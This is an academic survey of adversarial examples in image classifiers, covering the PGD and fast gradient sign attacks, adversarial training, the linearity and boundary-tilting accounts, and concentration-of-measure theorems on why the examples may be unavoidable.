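# Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks: Contributing Factors and Safety-Critical Use

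## What adversarial examples are and what counts as a cause

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In the standard example, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labeled the photograph correctly now labels it an ostrich. Adversarial examples also occur in speech recognition and malware detection. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) report in *A decade of adversarial examples* that attackers can find them for every current type of image classifier. Autonomous cars and face-recognition systems depend on such classifiers. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in deep networks since 2013 and still disagree about why they occur.

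### How a classifier arrives at an answer

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take an image as a list of numbers and return one label from a fixed set. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers use to try out methods, each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the list $x$ holds 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

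Training uses a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the *loss*, $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $y$ for the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. The training software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

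An attacker can apply the same calculus to the image by holding the weights fixed and taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one entry per pixel. Each entry is positive if brightening that pixel raises the loss and negative if it lowers the loss, and the entry's size shows how steeply the loss changes. Changing each pixel in the direction that raises the loss pushes the network towards an error.

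### The definition

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the network gives to $x$. The altered image $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

- $f(x) = y$, so the network was right to begin with;
- $f(x + \delta) \neq y$;
- $\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$, so the change stays within a limit;
- the correct label of $x + \delta$ is still $y$.

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, and the double bars stand for a *norm*, which measures the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can rank changes in opposite order. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while turning a single black pixel white gives 1 on both. The L0 "norm" counts the altered pixels. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial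 Examples on Object Recognition*, treat the choice of measure as an open question, which is reasonable because none of these norms matches human judgement well. Trusov and colleagues observe, for example, that two signatures by the same person look alike but differ greatly pixel by pixel.

Checking that the correct label stays the same requires a judge outside the network. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes this explicit by including an oracle, an ideal labeller, in the definition. Most experimenters instead set a small limit on the perturbation and assume that no change within it could alter what the picture shows.

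An attack is *untargeted* if any wrong label will do and *targeted* if the attacker wants a particular one. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Biggio and Roli, calls these "error-generic" and "error-specific". In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the network and its weights and can compute gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker cannot see inside the network, but definitions differ on whether the attacker can query it. Serban and colleagues allow queries, whereas Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, call that grey-box and keep "black-box" for an attacker with only public information. Even that attacker can train a substitute network on similar data and attack it, hoping that the result also fools the real target. An attack that does so is said to *transfer*.

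*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Researchers can't try every change, so they run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of inputs the network still classifies correctly. The true figure may be lower than this, but not higher. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports 93.2% for a network trained on MNIST with one run of a 40-step attack, and 89.3% for the same network with a 100-step attack started from 20 different points.

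### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The attack in that measurement was *projected gradient descent* (PGD), the standard white-box method. For the L-infinity norm it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
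4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection. Keep all values in the valid range too.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

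The attack increases the loss, so the "descent" is on the negative of the loss. A targeted version lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, so a pixel that began at 0.5 could end anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their budget was 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes one step of the full size $\varepsilon$.

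The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so a method as simple as PGD might not find one close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods do not find them.

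The same paper put defence into one formula with attack. *Adversarial training* looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the most damaging allowed change to each image. The outer part chooses weights that make the average worst-case loss small. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current images, then updates the weights on the attacked copies. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update moves the weights in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Real networks meet neither condition, so the case for the method rests on experiments, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily.

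### The discovery

People were deliberately fooling learned classifiers well before deep learning. Serban and colleagues date the first publication on this to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by changing the wording of the e-mails. Two papers from 2013 recast the task as an optimization problem.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted 2017), a computer security paper, already used an attack that repeated a gradient step followed by a projection back to a maximum distance from the original input. It tested the attack on detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attack only added keywords, and the file stayed malicious throughout. Against a linear detector, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough. An attacker who did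 not know the detector, but had trained a substitute on 100 sample files, did almost as well. Small neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, because their output was almost flat far from the decision boundary and the search had no useful gradient to follow. Adding a term that pulled the file towards typical harmless files allowed the search to progress.

The other paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), gave the phenomenon its name. It looked for the smallest change, in L2 norm, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, by minimizing a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for that label. Changes averaging 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale made AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, label a bus, a dog and other pictures "ostrich". It was surprising both that such small changes worked and that images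 altered to fool one network often fooled others, which is called transfer. To test transfer, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained one network on each, and trained a third, with larger layers, on the first half. Digits altered to fool the first network caused error rates of 26.2% in the larger network and 5.9% in the network trained on the other half, compared with roughly 2.5% for random noise of the same size. When the changes were scaled up by about two-thirds, those rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise barely moved. Transfer to a network with different training data was therefore weak at the minimum distortion but strong just above it.

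Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs sit in "pockets" so improbable that they almost never occur in a test set, yet scattered so densely that one lies near every image, much as there is a rational number near every real one. Zhang and colleagues record an objection from Tanay and Griffin that the analogy does not explain how pockets would form. Szegedy's own measurements are a bigger problem for the explanation. An average distortion of 0.062 made a plain linear classifier on MNIST get every training image wrong, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the two multi-layer networks. But a linear classifier divides the space of images into a few convex regions with flat boundaries, which leaves no room for pockets. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, points out that people had read these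 results as a flaw of deep networks when linear models have the same problem.

### What they are not

Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, about sixteen times the size of their adversarial changes, until a person could hardly read them. The classifier still got 51% of the noisy digits right, but none of the adversarial ones. The harm comes from the direction of the change, and a random direction is almost never a harmful one.

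The line between adversarial examples and ordinary *distribution shift* is less clear. Distribution shift means that the inputs in use differ from the training data, as when a network trained on summer roads encounters snow. Unlike an adversarial change, the snow is not designed to cause an error. Adversarial examples can still be described as a kind of shift, since the altered images do not occur in the training set. Trusov and colleagues consider this view but point out that it cannot be a complete explanation, because image generators can now produce adversarial images that look like normal members of the data.

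*Poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself and so changes what the network learns. In a *backdoor* attack, a type of poisoning, the network behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner. An image with the trigger can look just like an adversarial one, but it exploits a weakness the attacker planted, whereas an adversarial example exploits one that arose from training without tampering. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, separates poisoning from evasion, the security term for adversarial examples. A study of causes must also keep them separate, because the cause of a backdoor is already known.

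### Hard cases

A small change can alter what a picture really shows. Trusov and colleagues reproduce an example in which a change with a small L2 norm removes an aeroplane from the sky. The result is not an adversarial example, because a network that stops labelling the image "aeroplane" has made no mistake. At large budgets, this problem affects every image. Mądry and colleagues note that anyone allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and they use this to dispute an earlier paper's report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. No classifier could truly have that accuracy. The earlier paper reported it because its attack was too weak to find the grey image.

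The reverse also occurs, when a small change to the input alters the correct answer but not the network's. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes that led human labellers to assign a new class. Networks with proven stability at that distance kept the old class, so a sound proof guaranteed a wrong answer. These networks failed because they were too insensitive to the change, whereas adversarial examples exploit too much sensitivity. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against adversarial examples made the insensitivity worse. Robust accuracy is therefore meaningful only when the perturbation budget is too small to change the correct label.

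An adversarial change can be visible. The definition requires that the change stay within a limit and leave the correct answer the same. A large visible patch, such as a printed sticker, exceeds any small L-infinity budget, but the limit can instead be an area within which the attacker may print anything. Trusov and colleagues show a shadow on a speed-limit sign that makes a network read 25 as 35. Drivers can see the shadow, but the sign is still an adversarial example because they can also still read the 25.

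Some images have no single correct label, such as the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The definition requires a correct label $y$, so it does not apply to these images, and experiments must exclude them or accept some noise in the results.

### What counts as a cause

Something is a *contributing factor* if changing it, while holding everything else fixed, changes how easily the network is fooled. Identifying one therefore takes experiments, and Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) add in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* that these should run in both directions. Papers on defences typically show that fixing some supposed flaw raises accuracy under attack. This proves that the fix works, but to show that the flaw matters, researchers should also make it worse and check that robustness falls.

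In their own test, they varied the distance between classes across three datasets with the same image size and eleven classes each. In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, so images from different classes were often closer together than images from the same class. The second used ordinary object categories. In the third, each class was random noise within its own band of brightness, which kept the classes well apart. Robustness rose in that order, as predicted. But edited photographs, objects and noise differ in many ways besides distance, so "the rest held fixed" overstates how well the comparison was controlled. A smaller follow-up, in which robustness declined as they increased the overlap between brightness bands, is cleaner evidence.

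Accuracy on unaltered inputs is one of the things that must stay fixed, because a classifier that ignores its input is impossible to fool but useless. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, a very strong penalty on large weights more than doubled the distortion needed to defeat the linear classifier, from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

A factor that passes the intervention test may be a sufficient, necessary or partial cause. It is *sufficient* if it produces the vulnerability without the other suspected factors, and *necessary* if removing it eliminates the vulnerability. A *partial* cause does neither and only raises or lowers robust accuracy. Depth is not necessary, because linear classifiers are also vulnerable. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that storing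 more features than a network has dimensions can create adversarial examples on its own. They show this in small synthetic settings, which are well suited to testing sufficiency but leave open how much the mechanism contributes in a large network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may be the primary cause. In toy models, they changed robustness by changing the overlap between features, and changed the overlap by changing robustness. In ResNet18, a real image network, they intervened only on robustness and found that the overlap changed too. This result fits their hypothesis, but it would also occur if adversarial training reduced vulnerability and feature overlap separately.

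No explanation of adversarial examples is generally accepted. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey by Akhtar and colleagues, found that many hypotheses fail to generalize and that the remaining ones often conflict. Zhang and colleagues still call the cause an open question, and Gorton and Lewis in effect do too. Even the agreed facts support different readings. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which rules out any cause peculiar to one network's weights. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) takes this as evidence that the data or the learning process is responsible, while *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) locates the source in the geometry of the models. Trusov and colleagues conclude by elimination that the training algorithm is the cause. They rule out the architecture because networks can in principle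 approximate any reasonable function, including a person's way of labelling images, and they rule out the data because representative data adds no bias of its own. This argument works only if there is a single cause, but they also grant that robust training would take far more data than is feasible, which suggests that a shortage of data is a second cause.

Causes can also combine. Li and colleagues shrank the weights of a digit classifier and, separately, dropped the requirement that its output probabilities add up to 1. Each change lowered the network's confidence in its wrong answers, but neither consistently improved accuracy under attack. When they used output layers that removed both the final linear weights and the sum-to-one rule, accuracy under attack settled at a clearly higher level. The result needs repeating with a stronger attack, since they used the one-step method. Their new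 output layers are also built on bell-shaped functions that go flat away from the centre, the same property that made the PDF detectors look safe in 2013. If the result holds, though, researchers who varied each factor alone would have wrongly ruled out both.

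## Many small input changes that add up

The first detailed explanation of adversarial examples starts from the fact that linear classifiers have them too. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

### The linear argument

A linear classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score, $w \cdot x + b$. The sign of the score decides between two classes. The argument has four steps:

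1. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, the sum of all the products $w_i\delta_i$.
2. An attacker with an L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$ can choose each pixel's change separately. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracts $\varepsilon$ where it is negative. The score then moves by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where the L1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.
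3. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, this comes to $\varepsilon m n$. The budget limits each pixel but not the sum, so the total grows with the number of pixels.
4. Deep networks are almost linear near any given input, so they have the same weakness.

The last step in the argument depends on how people build networks. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As long as no unit switches between those two states, a network of ReLUs is exactly linear in its input. Engineers prefer ReLUs because they make training easier, so Goodfellow and colleagues see a tension between ease of training and resistance to adversarial examples.

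A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, three per pixel. If the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average size is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$, so the worst-case change moves the score by about $120{,}000\,\varepsilon\sigma$. Random sign noise also changes every input by $\varepsilon$, but raises or lowers each one at random. Most of the contributions cancel, so the score typically moves by only $\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\,\varepsilon\sigma$. The worst-case change therefore moves the score about 310 times as far as noise of the same size per pixel. For $n$ inputs the ratio is $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, which is only about 22 for a 784-pixel greyscale image of a digit.

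### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but its gradient does the same job. For a small change,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\delta$, with the gradient in place of $w$. By the reasoning in step 2, the most damaging change is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

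This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran an optimization for every image. The method is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. One such classifier, trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under a budget of 0.25. In the linear case, adversarial training simplifies to subtracting $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from each example's margin, which is how far its score lies on the correct side of the decision threshold.

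The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time. It labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change of 0.007 per input value. The pattern of changes on its own looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that the change is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit PNG file, so the attacker has to feed the numbers directly into the network.

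The method also worked on smaller networks. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, it produced error rates of 99.9% on a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. A successful one-step attack is only indirect evidence of linearity. Better evidence comes from a maxout network's logits, which changed in long straight segments as an image moved along the attack direction. The wrong label also held over a wide range of step sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

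Near-linearity might also explain transfer, if networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on that task. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier examples that had fooled the maxout network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near a stored template, replaced the linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%.

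They also present RBF networks as evidence that nonlinear models resist attack, but the results support this only for confidence. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, though its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Their attempts to train deeper networks with similar units ended in high training error, so they did not compare a strongly nonlinear network with a near-linear one of equal accuracy, which would be the most important test of the hypothesis.

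### Gradients grow with image size

In the formula $\varepsilon m n$, vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the average weight stays the same size. The average weight usually shrinks as inputs are added, because engineers start a network with smaller weights when each neuron has more inputs, to keep signals from growing or fading too much between layers. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that typical weights then shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the total grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

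They prove this for deep ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, under these assumptions:

- each ReLU blocks its signal half the time, regardless of the weights;
- the neurons form layers, and no path from input to output visits a layer twice;
- the weights have mean 0 and variance 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated;
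- every pixel reaches the output through the same pattern of layer sizes.

In the proof, the gradient of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the active paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Because the weights have random signs, the cross terms average to zero when the sum is squared. A wider layer adds paths but has smaller weights, and the two effects cancel exactly. The average squared gradient per pixel is therefore $1/n$, so a typical entry has size $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the L1 norm over all $n$ pixels grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The same growth holds for L2 attacks if the budget rises with image size so that the change per pixel stays constant.

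These assumptions describe a network before training, so the evidence for trained networks comes from experiments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Copying adds inputs without adding information, which helps separate the effect of input size from that of image content. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew like $\sqrt{n}$ after training, and vulnerability grew with it. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this dependence on size and eventually removed it, though by then accuracy had begun to fall.

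The attack budget in this test was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. A linear approximation should work well at that scale, so the result is weaker evidence about the much larger budgets in common use. Even at this scale, the approximation was imperfect, because the gradient was on average only half as large at the original images as in their surroundings. That may be why multi-step attacks and defences work better than one-step versions.

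In a separate comparison with a budget of 0.5%, they trained networks in several ways, some on attacked images and some with a direct penalty on the gradient. The two approaches gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and the average gradient norm nearly determined how vulnerable a network was, regardless of the training method. This is good evidence that small-budget attacks exploit large gradients, but it doesn't explain why training leaves the gradients large.

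Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the growth in vulnerability with input dimension to the classifier. Other theorists derive it from the way data spread out in high-dimensional space (concentration of measure). But neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so higher-resolution images should be easier to classify.

### Linear classifiers that are not fragile

Linearity in high dimensions is not sufficient to make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, constructed a robust linear classifier of large images. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, on 5,000 images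 of each class. It learned to ignore the left half and to weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the weights to the boundary has to turn the right half grey, and going further produces a real member of the other class.

They also dispute the claim that the sum grows with dimension, because the score grows too. When they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the SVM's error rate stayed at 2.7%. The L2 norm of the change needed to fool it on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes.

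Both objections are right about the strong claim, but a more careful linear account can absorb them. The smallest L-infinity change that brings an image to a linear boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}$$

In the black-and-white example, the small changes add up over 5,000 pixels, but so does the difference between the classes, and the ratio stays at 0.5. With random weights unrelated to the image, the numerator grows only like $\sqrt{n}$ while the denominator grows like $n$, so the ratio shrinks as images get larger. This would also reconcile the two enlargement experiments, if the SVM's weights followed the enlarged digits smoothly while the convolutional networks' gradients still looked more random. Fragility then depends on both the number of weights and how well they line up with the real difference between the classes.

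Tanay goes further in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, arguing that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. He cites a vulnerable classifier with two inputs and a robust one with 785. The second classifier does show that high dimension is not sufficient. With only two inputs, however, random noise does almost as much harm as an attack. Adversarial examples are puzzling because images withstand random noise but not a deliberately chosen change of the same size, and that difference does require high dimension.

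### Boundary tilting

In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate two classes correctly on the sheet but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet everywhere. A small step off the sheet then crosses the boundary.

In the linear case one angle measures the lean. Draw a line between the average images of the two classes, $i$ and $j$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between this line and the weight vector. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that for classes of equal size the average distance from the training images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

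$$d_{\mathrm{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|j - i\|\cos\theta$$

The distance is greatest when the weights point straight from one average to the other, and approaches zero as $\theta$ approaches 90°. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary need not reduce accuracy. In an example from the 2016 paper, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across it, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If the tilting direction is at right angles to the line between the averages, then by the formula above the same tilt cuts the average distance to about a sixth.

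They attribute the tilt to overfitting. To test this, they replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise. An SVM with regularization, a penalty on large weights, misclassified some of the noisy images and tilted by only 3°. Without regularization, the SVM fitted every training image and tilted by 87°, and barely visible changes with no recognizable pattern could now fool it. The number of inputs and the linearity of the classifier were the same in both runs, so neither can explain the difference.

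One of their own results complicates the overfitting explanation by showing that a classifier can tilt sharply and still generalize well. When they rescaled each pixel of the MNIST digits before training and chose the best-performing regularization, the test error fell to 1.2%, but the boundary tilted by about 86°. Rescaling had amplified pixels at the edge of the image that almost never vary, and the classifier relied on them.

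There is less evidence for deep networks. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step, lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. It also made the changes needed to fool the network larger and more visibly meaningful. The comparison showed one example of each digit, and Tanay and Griffin report that weight decay helps less as models become more nonlinear. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks stay closer to the sheet of real images.

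### Testing linearity by shrinking the weights

Li and colleagues tested linearity directly by using weight decay to shrink the weights of their digit classifier. Only confidence responded consistently, so they conclude that linearity contributes to the classifier's high confidence in wrong answers, but they do not claim to have linked it to the errors.

This is a weak test, because a ReLU network with small weights is just as linear as one with large weights. Halving the weights and offsets of the last layer halves every logit, which lowers the network's confidence but doesn't change the label it gives any image. To the extent that weight decay only rescales a network, the linear account predicts the pattern they found. Their bell-shaped output layers did change the linearity itself, but only in the last layer and alongside other changes.

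### Why these directions?

Near-linearity explains well why gradient attacks take little computation. One gradient, measured at the original image, predicts how the network will respond to a small change in every pixel at once, so an attacker rarely has to search. Near-linearity does not explain why the gradient points in directions that mean nothing to a person. Step 2 of the argument takes the weights as given, and even a linear classifier is hard to fool if its weights are well aligned.

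Overfitting may make networks sensitive to many small input changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training progressed, gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images, and that stopping training early reduced vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues object that overfitted models should each make different errors, yet adversarial examples transfer between models. A shared cause in the data would explain this transfer better. Random starting weights that persist through training, or features forced to share overlapping directions, could also leave a network sensitive to input directions in which real images hardly vary.

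## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes them unavoidable

Near-linearity explains how many small changes add up, but not why a network's errors lie so close to almost every image. Some theorists argue that in a space with thousands of dimensions, any classifier's errors must lie this close. If this held for photographs, training could push errors further away only by making them extremely rare. Researchers accept the mathematics but disagree about whether real images meet its assumptions.

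### Concentration of measure

On a globe, the band within a tenth of a radius of the equator's plane covers 10% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the same band covers all but about three parts in 100 million. A point's height above the equator is only one of 3,072 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so it is nearly always tiny.

In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies very close to any equator, so if an equator divides the sphere in half, nearly all of each half lies very close to the other. This is an example of *concentration of measure*, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost everything lies close to any set that holds a substantial share of the probability.

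The set can have any shape because of *isoperimetry*. The classical isoperimetric theorem is that a ball has the smallest surface area of all bodies with the same volume. Similarly, when a set on a sphere is expanded to include all points within some distance of it, it grows at least as much as a round cap of the same size, however scattered or ragged it is. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives the general rate at which the probability outside the expanded set shrinks, which is roughly $e^{-d\varepsilon^2}$ for an expansion of $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions.

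### From a few errors to errors everywhere

Now let the set be the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If this set holds a non-negligible share of the probability and the data are spread out as these results require, expanding the set slightly makes it cover nearly all of the probability. Most correctly classified inputs are then close to a misclassified one.

Suppose each of a point's 3,072 coordinates is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical point then has length $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4. If a classifier errs whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, it errs on 1% of points, and the errors fill a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A typical point has a first coordinate near 0, so it is about 2.3 from the nearest error, or about 4% of its length. In three dimensions the distance would also be about 2.3,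 but a typical point would have a length of only about 1.7.

A half-space is the best case for the defender. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the errors have probability $\mu$ below one half and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the median distance to the nearest error is at most

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Only a half-space reaches this limit in general. The limit also rises very slowly as accuracy improves. To double the distance in the example, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

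### What the theorems assume

The first theorem of this kind concerned an artificial task usually called "adversarial spheres". In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) placed data uniformly on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, and had networks predict which sphere a point came from. They proved that if a classifier's accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere is at least one half but below 1, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions.

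Real networks came close to this limit. With 500 dimensions and 50 million training points, a ReLU network made no errors on 20 million test points. A gradient search still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, although the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The search stayed on the spheres, so a boundary that tilts close to the data from outside, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, cannot explain these errors. But high dimension alone did not produce them. A network whose units square their inputs learned the task perfectly from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples, but it did have some when trained on a million points.

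Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result to every "normal Lévy family", meaning spaces in which the probability further than $b$ from any set holding at least half of it is at most $k_1e^{-k_2b^2n}$, for constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. Spheres, Gaussians and cubes qualify, and so do groups of rotations, a case that *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies to networks with random weights. The proof has two steps:

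1. Suppose at least half of all inputs were further than $b$ from any error. By concentration, almost everything would lie within $b$ of those inputs, and this would include some of the errors, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error.
2. These inputs now form a set large enough for concentration to apply again. A second expansion takes in nearly all the rest.

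For $n$-dimensional inputs of length about 1, a change of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough to cause an error. For inputs made of $n$ independent parts, the attacker has to alter only about $\sqrt{n}$ of them, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an efficient algorithm can find such changes. The theorem assumes that the classifier already makes some errors, so it does not apply to a perfect one.

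A third theorem covers even perfect classifiers. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images in the unit cube, where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. They assumed that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number $U$, and that the classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of a point with another label, with probability at least

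$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If the class fills the cube evenly, the density $U$ is 1, and a change of length 1 succeeds for at least 99.3% of images. That change is very small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 55.4 in 3,072 dimensions. If each pixel of the class uses only half of its range, the density rises to $2^{3072}$, and the formula gives no guarantee until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 26, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by nearly half of its full range. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how tightly real classes cluster.

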